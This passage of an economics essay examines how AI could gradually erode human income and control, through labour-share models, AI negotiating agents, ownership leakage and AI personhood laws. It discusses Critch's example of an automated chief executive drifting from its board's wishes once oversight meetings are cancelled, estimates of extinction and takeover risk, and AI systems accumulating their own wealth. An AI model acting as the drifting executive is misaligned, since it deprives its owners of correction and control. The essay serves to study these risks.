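The first claim is also open to dispute, because social systems may not have served most people well to begin with. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They concluded that when a majority of Americans disagree with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally loses. If they are right, ordinary people have less influence to lose than the first claim suggests, and less to use in preventing further losses. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that human participation gives people some influence now. But if that influence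 is already small, their proposed remedies would be harder to carry out, since many depend on governments that respond to citizens.

### Would a loyal firm act against its shareholders?

In the discussion under Critch's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked at what point an automated firm loyal to its shareholders would use its resources against their interests. Competition explains why firms produce and invest a great deal, but it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. A loyal AI manager could compete as hard as any other and still pay out the profits when shareholders asked for them. If food ran short, it would work as hard to secure food for them as it had to build factories.

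Critch answered with an example about company boards. At first, an automated chief executive meets regularly with its board to check that its decisions match the board's wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to manage without them. It warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, and the board accepts this. Every board wishes all the others would keep their meetings, but the boards never reach an agreement. This is the same as the two-firm game, with board meetings in place of night supervisors.

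Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board wants is misaligned. He saw preventing this as ordinary alignment research, which requires no special theory of competition. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because small imperfections accumulate. If a manager has a 99.99% chance of respecting its owners' wishes in each independent decision, its chance of doing so in all of 10,000 decisions is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. This calculation is too pessimistic if owners can discover and correct mistakes, but they give up some of that ability when they cancel the meetings.

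The two also disagreed about how much it costs to care about people. Christiano considered an investor who saves 95% of income in a world where the average is 99%. He estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, the investor's share is multiplied by

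*G*^(*s*/*a* − 1),

where *G* is the factor by which the economy grows, *s* is the investor's savings rate and *a* is the average rate. With Christiano's numbers this is about 0.69, a loss of 31%. An investor who saved only half of income would keep about 1% of the original share, but would still end up about 100 times richer. Christiano added that taxes normally transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers.

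Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when a group that cares only about efficiency might grow slightly faster than its competitors. The competitors would copy its methods to keep up, and each step would be too small to alarm a regulator. Christiano asked why such a group would grow faster than people who care about human flourishing but invest just as much, and they didn't settle the question.

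Another commenter argued that a few governments control much of the world's economy and could force a slowdown if honest AI advisers warned them of disaster. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century that cultures would race each other into giving up control, causing human extinction, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

Christiano's objection narrows the argument against relying on disunity for protection. As long as AI-run firms pay their profits to human shareholders, lost wages hurt people who own no stock but don't lower humans' share of total income. Critch therefore needs to explain how shareholders would lose those profits. His board example offers one explanation, which depends on owners giving up oversight faster than they learn to do without it.

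### People who resist

Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out opposition, and lists the social mechanisms he would expect to see. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its actual effects. Workers who blame AI for a factory closure will be just as angry if the real cause was a bad business decision. Such beliefs can lead to organised action. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Screenwriters in the United States went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that today's threatened workers may organise more effectively than earlier ones because many are highly skilled.

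He doesn't assume that they would win. The direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and people whose jobs depend on AI companies might form a powerful group defending AI. He also expects countries to diverge, which would make a uniform worldwide decline unlikely. The European Union's strong traditions of employment protection might soften the shock of job losses, while the Chinese government can control how companies introduce AI.

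To succeed, resistance has to reach most of the competitors in a market, as the two-firm game shows. If drivers could impose a cost of more than 3 on any haulier that dismissed its night supervisor, both firms would keep the role. If they could strike at only one firm, that firm would keep its supervisor and earn 4, while the other would dismiss its own and earn 13. The screenwriters had an advantage because they negotiated with the major studios as a group of employers, rather than one by one.

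Jedlička gives good reasons to expect that displacement will be uneven and that people will sometimes reverse it. But when they do, organised humans provide the protection. Disunity among AI systems may help them indirectly, since a single dominant AI company would probably find it easier than many divided ones to defeat a strike or buy off a government. Even divided companies can lobby for the same policies, though, and Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already share an incentive to oppose some forms of regulation.

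### AI systems as advocates for humans

Some AI systems might compete on behalf of people who can't keep up alone. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests faithfully at the speed of an automated economy. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that consumers' agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and negotiate, which would counter companies' use of AI to manipulate customers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) sees particular promise in using such agents to reduce online platforms' power over their users.

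*Choose Your Agent* (2026) supports this hope with an experiment. In it, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI system available as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The system's proposals created more total benefit for the group than proposals people made themselves. Participants who used it as an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions, and lost much of this advantage. The delegate used the same AI system and did better only because its proposals went to the other players without a human changing or rejecting them first. So people gained materially by giving up control over individual decisions, which makes delegation attractive even to those who worry about losing influence.

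An advocate's value also depends on who represents the other side. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate over real houses, cars and electronic devices. Buyers had a fixed budget and knew the retail price, while sellers also knew the estimated wholesale cost. The baseline was deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, represented both sides. Buyers with one of three weaker models paid roughly 1% to 2% more than the baseline. Sellers with a weaker model received 9.5% less on average, and those with GPT-3.5 received 14% less. These are changes in sale price, so the percentage loss in profit would be larger. The comparison covers only 39 deals that every pairing completed, and because the averages are in dollars, expensive items dominate them.

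Weaker agents also made obvious mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. Several models revealed their budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above the retail price. These models are old now, and current ones may avoid such errors. But the disadvantage came from the gap between the two sides, which can persist even as both improve.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. For one week, 69 employees had AI agents buy and sell items for them, each with a budget of $100. The agents interviewed the employees beforehand and then negotiated without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and the employees exchanged goods according to only one. In that version, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over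 $4,000. In two other versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku, the weaker model. For the same item, sellers received $2.68 more with Opus and buyers paid $2.45 less, when the mean price was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, so people with Haiku couldn't make up the difference that way.

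Participants didn't notice the difference, either. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. The participants were volunteers from a single company trading small items with colleagues, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other markets. Still, people who don't know they are getting worse deals have no reason to complain or look for a better advocate.

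The economist Alex Imas describes a marketplace experiment in which participants wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly. Delegating to AI therefore doesn't automatically put everyone on an equal footing.

In all these experiments, both sides represented humans or stood in for them. When a seller with a weak agent lost $2.68, another person gained it, so the human share of income didn't change. The results show that advocates protect people unequally. This inequality would mean a loss for humans as a whole only if AI-run firms regularly had better agents than people did and the firms' gains no longer reached any human owner. The first condition seems likely where large companies can afford much more computing than their customers.

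*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* discusses two ways to narrow the gap: a guaranteed basic agent for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. But it suggests that a solution won't be easy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes giving every user's agent an equal budget of virtual currency to bid for shared resources. This would prevent richer users from using their wealth to outbid others, but it wouldn't remove every advantage of a better agent. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, stronger models got better prices than weaker ones with the same budgets.

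Even equally good advocates would face the hauliers' problem. Suppose the cannery's owner, the workers and the neighbours each have an excellent AI advocate. The owner's advocate will still recommend the highest offer. The workers' advocate can negotiate better severance pay but can't make the owner refuse it. The advocates might work out a deal in which everyone contributes to keep the cannery locally owned, but each contributor would be tempted to let the others pay, so the advocates would need someone with the authority to enforce the deal.

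## How competition from AI lowers the wage share of income

An AI advocate can negotiate the best available wage for one of the town's dispatchers, but it can't change the haulier's alternatives. If an AI system does the same work for $10 an hour, the haulier has no reason to pay a person much more. This competition affects the wage share, which is the fraction of total income that pays for work, including benefits. Economists usually call it the labour share. The wage share can fall while the human share holds steady, and how far it falls depends on whether machines replace human labour or make it more useful.

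### Complements and substitutes

An ordinary lorry is useless without a driver and makes the driver far more productive, whereas a self-driving lorry does the driver's job. The elasticity of substitution measures where an economy lies between these cases. It is the percentage by which firms increase the capital they use per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. Capital here means machines, buildings, software and every other productive input except labour. Capital and labour are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

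The standard formula assumes that markets pay each input what one more unit of it adds to output:

labour share = (1 − *a*)*L*^*r* ÷ (*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*), with *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*,

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour, *a* the weight of capital in production and *σ* the elasticity of substitution. Total output is (*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*). If the elasticity is exactly 1, the labour share stays at 1 − *a* however much capital there is.

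Suppose the weights are equal and the economy starts with one unit of capital and one of labour, so each receives half of all income. Capital then grows a hundredfold while labour stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and *K*^*r* falls to 0.01, so the labour share is 0.5 ÷ 0.505, or about 99%. With an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5 and *K*^*r* rises to 10, so the labour share is 0.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 9%.

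| | At the start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Labour share | 50% | 99% | 9% |
| Wage | 0.50 | 1.96 | 2.75 |
| Income from capital | 0.50 | 0.02 | 27.50 |

When machines complement workers, the owners of capital have a hundred times as many machines but earn 96% less, because there aren't enough workers to use them. When machines substitute for workers, workers lose most of their share of income, but their wage rises 5.5 times and ends up higher than when machines complement them.

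### When a machine can do the whole job

More capital raises wages less when machines are closer substitutes for people. With an elasticity of substitution of 10, the same hundredfold increase in capital raises the wage by only 47%. If machines are perfect substitutes, the increase doesn't raise the wage at all, because adding machines no longer makes workers more productive.

The formula also holds the quality of each machine fixed, whereas AI systems get cheaper and better. A trucking company will pay a dispatcher no more than an AI system costs for the same work. If that cost falls from $10 an hour to $1, the most the dispatcher can earn in the job also falls to $1 an hour.

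Rivalry among AI developers speeds up the fall in the wage share. Suppose an AI system that can do dispatchers' work costs $1 an hour to run, and dispatchers would rather leave than work for less than $15. A single developer could take all the work by charging $14 and would have little reason to go lower. If several developers compete, the price falls towards $1. The dispatchers lose their jobs in both cases, but if developers compete, anyone who wants to return has to match a much lower price.

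Customers, including dispatchers, benefit from that lower price. If machines did all the work in an economy and became ten times cheaper at every job at once, prices would fall as much as wages, and a day's pay would buy as much as before. But dispatchers are worse off when AI improves faster at dispatching than at growing food or building houses.

### Why labour has kept much of its share so far

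Capital and labour have mostly been complements in the past. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital doesn't easily replace labour. Among countries with the most advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to pay a smaller share of income to capital, as expected if the two are complements.

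Trammell and Patel note that inventors have mostly tried to save labour rather than capital, which suggests that labour was the scarcer input. They also argue that if machines could already replace workers, they could build more machines without them, and each improvement in technology could permanently raise the growth rate. But growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. For these reasons, Trammell and Patel reject the economist Thomas Piketty's view that accumulating capital has long tended to raise capital's share of income, but they think he will probably be right about the future.

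One reason to expect labour's share of income to fall is that rising wages make it more profitable to replace people. If labour kept a steady share of an economy that grew without limit, total wages would grow without limit too. A machine that can do everything a worker does might be too expensive to develop while the worker earns $50,000 a year, but not once the worker earns $5 million. So if such machines are possible at any price, somebody will eventually have a reason to build them.

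This argument also depends on customers being fairly willing to accept a machine-made version of what a nurse or a concert pianist provides, even if AI isn't a perfect replacement. If they instead spent a growing part of their income on human nurses and pianists as other goods got cheaper, labour would remain a bottleneck and its share could even rise. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, describes optimists who expect AI to increase demand for human-centred work in this way. In 2018, 60% of jobs were in professions that didn't exist in 1940, which is a strong reason to doubt that the labour share will collapse soon. It is less reassuring in the long run, because new professions protect workers only until AI systems can learn them.

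Some workers can also lose badly even when labour as a whole keeps its share of income. Tawil gives the example of hand-weavers in the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread.

### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

*We Won't be Missed*, by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. AGI makes it possible to automate every job, but automating all of them may not be worthwhile, since computing power used for one job isn't available for another. Restrepo also assumes that computing power grows without limit.

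He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and probably includes producing food and energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. His possible examples include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. In the long run, AI systems take part in every kind of bottleneck work and do most of it, while people may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves.

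A person who competes with AI systems then earns

wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to do the person's work.

In Restrepo's model, people who do supplementary work that firms haven't automated keep their jobs because they earn less than it would cost to automate the work. If they earned more than that, firms would save money by replacing them.

As computing power grows, the labour share falls towards zero even if wages never fall. Suppose replacing all human workers would take computing power worth $100 trillion a year. When the economy's computing power is also worth $100 trillion a year, workers receive at most half of all income. When it is worth $9,900 trillion, they receive at most 1%, though their wages may be the same as before.

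Restrepo's figures suggest this could take decades. He reports that a human brain performs an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and the economy's computers have a peak capacity of about 10²¹. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second, so computing power would have to grow 80,000-fold to match them. It grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and has grown faster since. But an AI system may need far less computing power than a brain to plan delivery routes or check invoices, in which case the labour share would fall much sooner.

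Workers as a group don't have to become poorer. Restrepo proves that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages are at least as high as they were before AGI. He imagines sending a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce everything as they used to. Their output there would equal their old wages. If they produced less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient. The proof applies only to total wages, so accountants' wages could fall while cooks' wages rise.

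The proof fails if production also needs something in limited supply, such as land, because workers in the zone would have to compete with AI-run firms for it. Suppose a machine can do exactly what a worker does, and landowners always receive 5% of income, roughly the share that Trammell and Patel give for natural resources today. If machines expand the effective workforce a hundredfold and the amount of land stays the same, wages fall by about 21% (100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79), even though the economy produces 79 times as much. If landowners received 20% of income, wages would fall by about 60%. Restrepo thinks the scope for such losses is limited, partly because AI could help expand the supply of land and energy.

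How wages change on the way to this economy depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate gradually, total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is the quality of algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and wages can drop suddenly.

Suppose AI can do all of a surveyor's work except inspect old drains. Surveyors who inspect drains may become very well paid, because the work can't be finished without them. When a robot learns to inspect drains, their pay drops at once to the cost of the robot. High or rising pay in an occupation is therefore poor evidence that AI won't replace it.

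### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

A common reply to fears of mass unemployment is that people will always have some work worth doing, even if AI is better at everything. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this argument in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, in connection with Restrepo's paper. Even if AGI were as far above humans as humans are above ants, it would have opportunity costs, because doing one thing would leave it less capacity for others. It could therefore gain by leaving some work to humans.

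The economist David Ricardo developed the theory of comparative advantage to explain trade between countries, but it also applies to work divided between people and AI systems. Suppose that in one hour a haulier's AI system can plan 1,000 delivery routes or answer 100 complaints, while a person can plan one route or answer two complaints. The AI system is better at both, but in the time it takes to answer one complaint it could plan ten routes, while the person could plan only half a route in the time they take to answer one. The haulier therefore gets more done if the person answers complaints and the AI system plans the routes.

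But if an hour of the AI system costs $10, the system can answer two complaints for 20 cents, so the haulier won't pay a person more than 20 cents an hour to answer them. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade at some wage, but that wage need not cover food and rent. At 20 cents an hour, the person would need other income to survive, and a legal minimum wage would eliminate the job.

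Even the guarantee of trade assumes that dealing with people costs nothing. If the haulier had to spend 30 cents an hour on training and supervision, it would lose money by employing a person even at a wage of zero.

Restrepo corrects another common version of the argument, in which AI and humans specialise completely and some essential work is left to humans alone. The supply of this bottleneck work would stay roughly fixed while AI systems produced more and more of everything else, so the economy would gain by moving computing power into it. In Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. When one country is much larger, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. With AGI, the larger "country" is the AI systems, and the cost of computing sets the price of human work.

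### The labour share and employment in 2026

Labour's share of output in US businesses outside farming was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was highest at the end of 1960, at 66.2%. The familiar figure of about 60% therefore describes the decades after the Second World War better than 2026.

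The Department of Commerce publishes a different measure, which covers the whole economy. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The figure is lower than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, which the Bureau estimates and includes.

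AI can't be responsible for most of the decline in labor's share of income. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before the release of ChatGPT. By the 2010s, labor's share in nonfarm businesses was already mostly between 54% and 57%.

Recent figures still do not fit the hopeful example well, in which workers lose share but earn much more. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.2%, while hourly compensation fell by 0.1% after inflation. In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The labour share therefore fell again unless businesses cut prices at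 least as fast.

We can't tell from these numbers whether machines have started to replace labour across the economy, because labour's share also falls when firms gain the power to charge customers more or pay workers less. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI, greater efficiency and better use of existing staff as possible reasons why output is growing faster than hours worked.

Evidence about jobs is mixed too. Tawil cites a Stanford preprint from November 2025 which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other groups, but had not changed for older workers or in occupations with little exposure. Tawil adds that other reputable sources dispute AI's effect on the labour market. Any job losses have been too small to reduce total hours worked, which were 0.2% higher in nonfarm businesses in the second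 quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

The effect on employment may be small because an AI system that can do many of a worker's tasks may still be unable to do the whole job. In tests that Tawil describes, professionals judged the output of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, to be at least as good as human work on 83% of a sample of workplace tasks. On freelance projects that would take a person several days, the best system tested by that month met the human standard only about 4% of the time. Models have improved since then. If a project still needs a person to finish it, that person can benefit from a cheaper AI system, but if the system can complete the project alone, its price limits what the person can charge.

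## Whether owning capital preserves the human share

People who can no longer earn much from work could live on what they own. If the town's residents hold every share in the hauliers, the cannery and the bank, dividends replace their wages. The human share of income then holds steady as long as humans keep owning nearly everything. Beren Millidge doubts they would, even if they started with all the capital and nobody took any of it by force.

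His historical example is the landed aristocracy of the Industrial Revolution, which became a minor economic force within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. Before industrialisation, this small class dominated politics and owned most of the land, which was most of the productive wealth. Its capital made it seem well placed to own the new factories, canals and railways, which needed large investments.

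### Why owners might lose ground

Millidge gives five reasons why this happened and could happen again. The first is that a new economy rewards new kinds of capital. Factories earned far more than farmland, and people starting with one small factory could overtake families with great estates. In an AI economy, the best returns might come from computing power, or from assets nobody has thought of yet. Many people own the wrong things for such a change. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, and Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house is almost useless for building or running machines. The $411,000 price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

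Owners could try to protect themselves by buying a small piece of everything, as an index fund does with listed companies. But much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from young firms that most investors can't buy into, and some of these firms need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, according to Trammell and Patel.

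Owners also don't capture all the value their capital makes possible. Suppose a resident has three identical workshops to rent out, and three AI-run firms could earn $100,000, $70,000 and $40,000 a year in them. If the resident knew what each firm could earn, they would charge each a different rent and collect almost $210,000. If they can't tell the firms apart, they have to set one rent, and do best at $70,000, which brings in $140,000. The most productive firm then keeps $30,000 a year to reinvest, and one workshop stays empty. Feudal landlords did better because they knew roughly what a field would yield. Landlords knew much less about what a cotton mill would earn, and competition between them kept rents down further.

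These losses compound when growth is rapid, because whoever captured value in one round of growth owns part of the wealth created in the next. Owners also have limited control over what they keep, because managers know more about a company than its shareholders do and care more about it than an investor with small holdings in a thousand companies does. Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that think faster than the owners. Humans could therefore lose practical control of the economy well before they lose legal ownership of it.

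The aristocracy is a weaker precedent than it appears. In some countries aristocrats lost their estates to revolution or land reform rather than to better competitors. The industrialists who overtook them also had their own purposes and a legal right to keep what they earned. One of Millidge's readers objected that AI systems which reliably served their owners would have no such purposes. It would be as if the aristocracy had entered the Industrial Revolution with a matching share of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching it. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest for AI systems that pursue their own goals or that human owners can't supervise.

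### How quickly a small leak adds up

Suppose humans own everything at first, and a fraction *l* of the value created in each round of investment escapes to AI systems. If each round's wealth replaces the last, the human share after *n* rounds is

(1 − *l*)^*n*.

With a leak of 1%, the share halves in about 69 rounds. With a leak of 10%, it halves in about 7.

Wealth usually lasts longer than this, and the leak then matters less. If the old stock remains and total wealth grows by a factor *G* in each round, only the new wealth leaks, and each round multiplies the human share by

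1 − *l*(*G* − 1)/*G*.

When wealth doubles each round, half of it is new, so the human share falls only half as fast. The table shows how many rounds it takes for that share to halve.

| Value that escapes | New wealth replaces old | Old wealth remains, total doubles | Old wealth remains, total grows 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 138 | 2,380 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 | 238 |

If a round is a year, the last column describes growth at about today's pace, and even a 10% leak takes more than two centuries to halve the human share. In an economy that doubles every year, the same leak takes about 14 years to halve the share. Millidge's worry therefore depends on both a leak and very fast growth.

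Nobody has measured how much value leaks from humans to AI systems. Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new value today, but the rest goes to other people, so it doesn't lower the human share. His calculation also assumes that value flows only from humans to AI systems, whereas AI-run firms would pay rent, buy from people and make mistakes that people profit from. If humans lose a fraction *l* to AI systems in each round and AI systems lose a fraction *m* of their wealth to humans, the human share under full replacement settles at *m*/(*l* + *m*) instead of falling to zero. With a 10% leak to AI systems and a 5% leak back, humans end up with a third of the wealth.

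### Spending and saving

Like Christiano's investor who saved less than average, human owners could also lose ground simply by spending more than AI-run entities do. Suppose humans hold 90% of all wealth and AI-run entities hold 10%. Both earn 20% a year, but the AI-run entities reinvest everything, while humans spend a quarter of what they earn, so human wealth grows at 15%. With continuous growth, the two are level when

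0.9*e*^(0.15*t*) = 0.1*e*^(0.20*t*),

which gives *t* = ln 9 ÷ 0.05, or about 44 years. Humans are by then 729 times richer than at the start. After another 44 years their share is down to 10%.

In this example, human spending rises in step with human wealth. If people kept spending the same amount each year instead, the returns on a quarter of their initial wealth would cover it forever, and the other three quarters could grow at the full 20%. Their share would fall from 90% to about 87% and stay there. People would surely spend more as they became hundreds of times richer, but their spending might not grow as fast as their wealth. The rich already tend to save a larger fraction of their income than the poor.

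AI-run companies may have an advantage because they can keep money that a human owner would take out. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of the theory, describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms choose how much profit to pay their owners. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends never keeps more than a fixed reserve, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Firms that keep more of their profits last longer. Competition could therefore favour AI managers that pay shareholders less. Human owners needn't lose from this if they keep investing their dividends in new firms.

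### Which investors survive

Economists have studied a more general version of this contest since the 1950s, when some argued that markets would eliminate irrational firms and investors. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a version of this claim. Among investors who are equally patient and choose how much to save, those who make inaccurate predictions lose their wealth to those who make accurate ones.

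Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any economy with complete markets, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event. Whether an investor survives then depends only on patience and accuracy. For events that repeat independently, each investor has a survival index,

ln *b* − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where *b* is the weight the investor gives to next year's welfare relative to this year's, *p* is the true probability of each outcome and *q* is the investor's estimate of it. The sum is zero for a perfect forecaster and grows as the estimates get worse. Anyone whose index is below the highest one ends up with a vanishing share of consumption.

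Suppose the harvest is good in 60% of years. AI-run entities know this, while human investors put the chance at 50%. The sum for humans is then about 0.02. If both groups are equally patient, and each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, human consumption shrinks relative to AI-run entities' consumption by about 2% a year on average. At that rate, humans who start with 90% of consumption would be down to half after about 109 years. But greater patience can make up for worse forecasts. If the AI-run entities give next year a weight of 0.95 and humans give it 0.97, humans have the slightly higher index, and the AI-run entities lose out despite forecasting better.

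Inaccurate investors lose even though they agree to every trade. People who put the chance of a good harvest at 50% are almost certain that about half the harvests will be good over many years. They therefore willingly sell their claims on a future in which 60% are good, and they lose when that future arrives.

These results hold only under conditions that an AI economy might not meet. According to QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, the proofs assume that total output never exceeds an upper limit, whereas Millidge is considering explosive growth. With limited output, an investor whose share tends to zero eventually consumes almost nothing, so relative disempowerment becomes absolute. In an economy that keeps growing, the same investor might get richer forever.

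Real markets are also incomplete, so nobody can buy insurance against every way their skills might become obsolete. Blume and Easley showed that accurate investors can lose to inaccurate ones in such markets. If optimists bid up share prices, a sensible investor may spend more now and save less, which eventually leaves them with nothing. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studied investors whose attitude to risk is separate from their willingness to postpone spending. He found that for many plausible combinations of the two, investors with worse beliefs survive alongside better forecasters or even come to dominate them.

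Restricting trade might protect people who forecast badly. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) analyses restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs, and describes circumstances in which they make an economy better off when people hold different beliefs. In the harvest example, limiting how much of their future income people could bet would slow the losses of those who forecast badly.

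### If everyone has the same adviser

Human investors can use AI advice instead of making their own forecasts. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument in which AI takes over all work, including starting companies, and everyone has roughly equally good AI investment advice. Everyone then earns the same return, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and the distribution of wealth stays about the same. Alexander uses this to predict inequality among people, but it applies equally to humans and AI systems. If humans start with all the wealth and save as much as anyone else, they keep all of it.

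Trammell and Patel write that for shares to stay fixed, everyone must face the same tax rate, avoid sudden losses, save the same fraction and earn the same return. Good advisers can equalise only returns, and not completely, because someone with $100 billion can pay for more analysis than someone with $1,000. Advisers also don't equalise attitudes to risk.

The Kelly rule is to invest so as to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, this means staking 20% of one's wealth, which then grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. A cautious investor who always stakes 5% gains about 0.9% per bet. A reckless one who stakes 60% has the highest expected winnings of the three, but almost certainly loses money in the long run, at about 8% per bet. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors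 who follow something close to the Kelly rule almost certainly end up with nearly everything. Human owners who told their advisers to invest cautiously would therefore fall behind AI-run entities that didn't.

AI systems would still need a first source of money, and wages are an unpromising one. Industrial workers and founders could save because their labour was scarce, but AI workers can be copied, so competition among them would push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving nothing to save. In this respect, rivalry among AI systems protects human owners. The writer Matthew Barnett answers that AI systems might earn more than this at first, while they are scarce, or for longer if regulation made new ones expensive to create. He suggests that GPT-4o, an older model, could cover its running costs and perhaps have money left over if it could own itself and sell its work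 for $20 a month.

### Whether AI systems can own anything

An AI system has no legal right to keep those $20, because as of late 2026 it can't hold property in its own name. Several US states are writing this into law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had already passed laws against AI personhood, and that at least nine states had passed or considered declarations about AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Tennessee's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 to exclude AI systems from the legal definition of a "natural person" (AI Law Wiki, 2026). A Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Ohio's more specific House Bill 469 would prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership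 position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

Delaware, where more than two thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated, is considering a different approach. Its draft law would create the "artificial intelligence company", run by an AI agent. The company could hold and sell property at the agent's direction, and could sue and be sued in its own name (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). The proposed trial would last 30 months, and an AI-run company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). Each company would have one member, either a person or an organisation, who would have to keep it adequately funded but would generally not be liable for its debts. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had yet introduced the draft in the legislature (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI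 run companies, as a test*, 2026).

Even under this draft, the AI agent would own nothing. The company would own the property, and it would still have a member. But that member could be another company, so several layers might separate an AI-run business from any human. The draft would also exempt many of these companies' regulatory filings from Delaware's freedom of information law, which could make it harder for outsiders to find out how much AI-run companies earn and spend.

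Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank criticizes the limit on liability in an abstract that Solum (2026) reprints in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. Zucca argues that people can create AI entities at almost no cost, so an owner can split one business into many small entities, each with little money to pay for the harm it causes. Many of these entities may also run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them. Victims would then bear costs that the owners avoided, so some humans would gain at the expense of others without any AI system owning anything.

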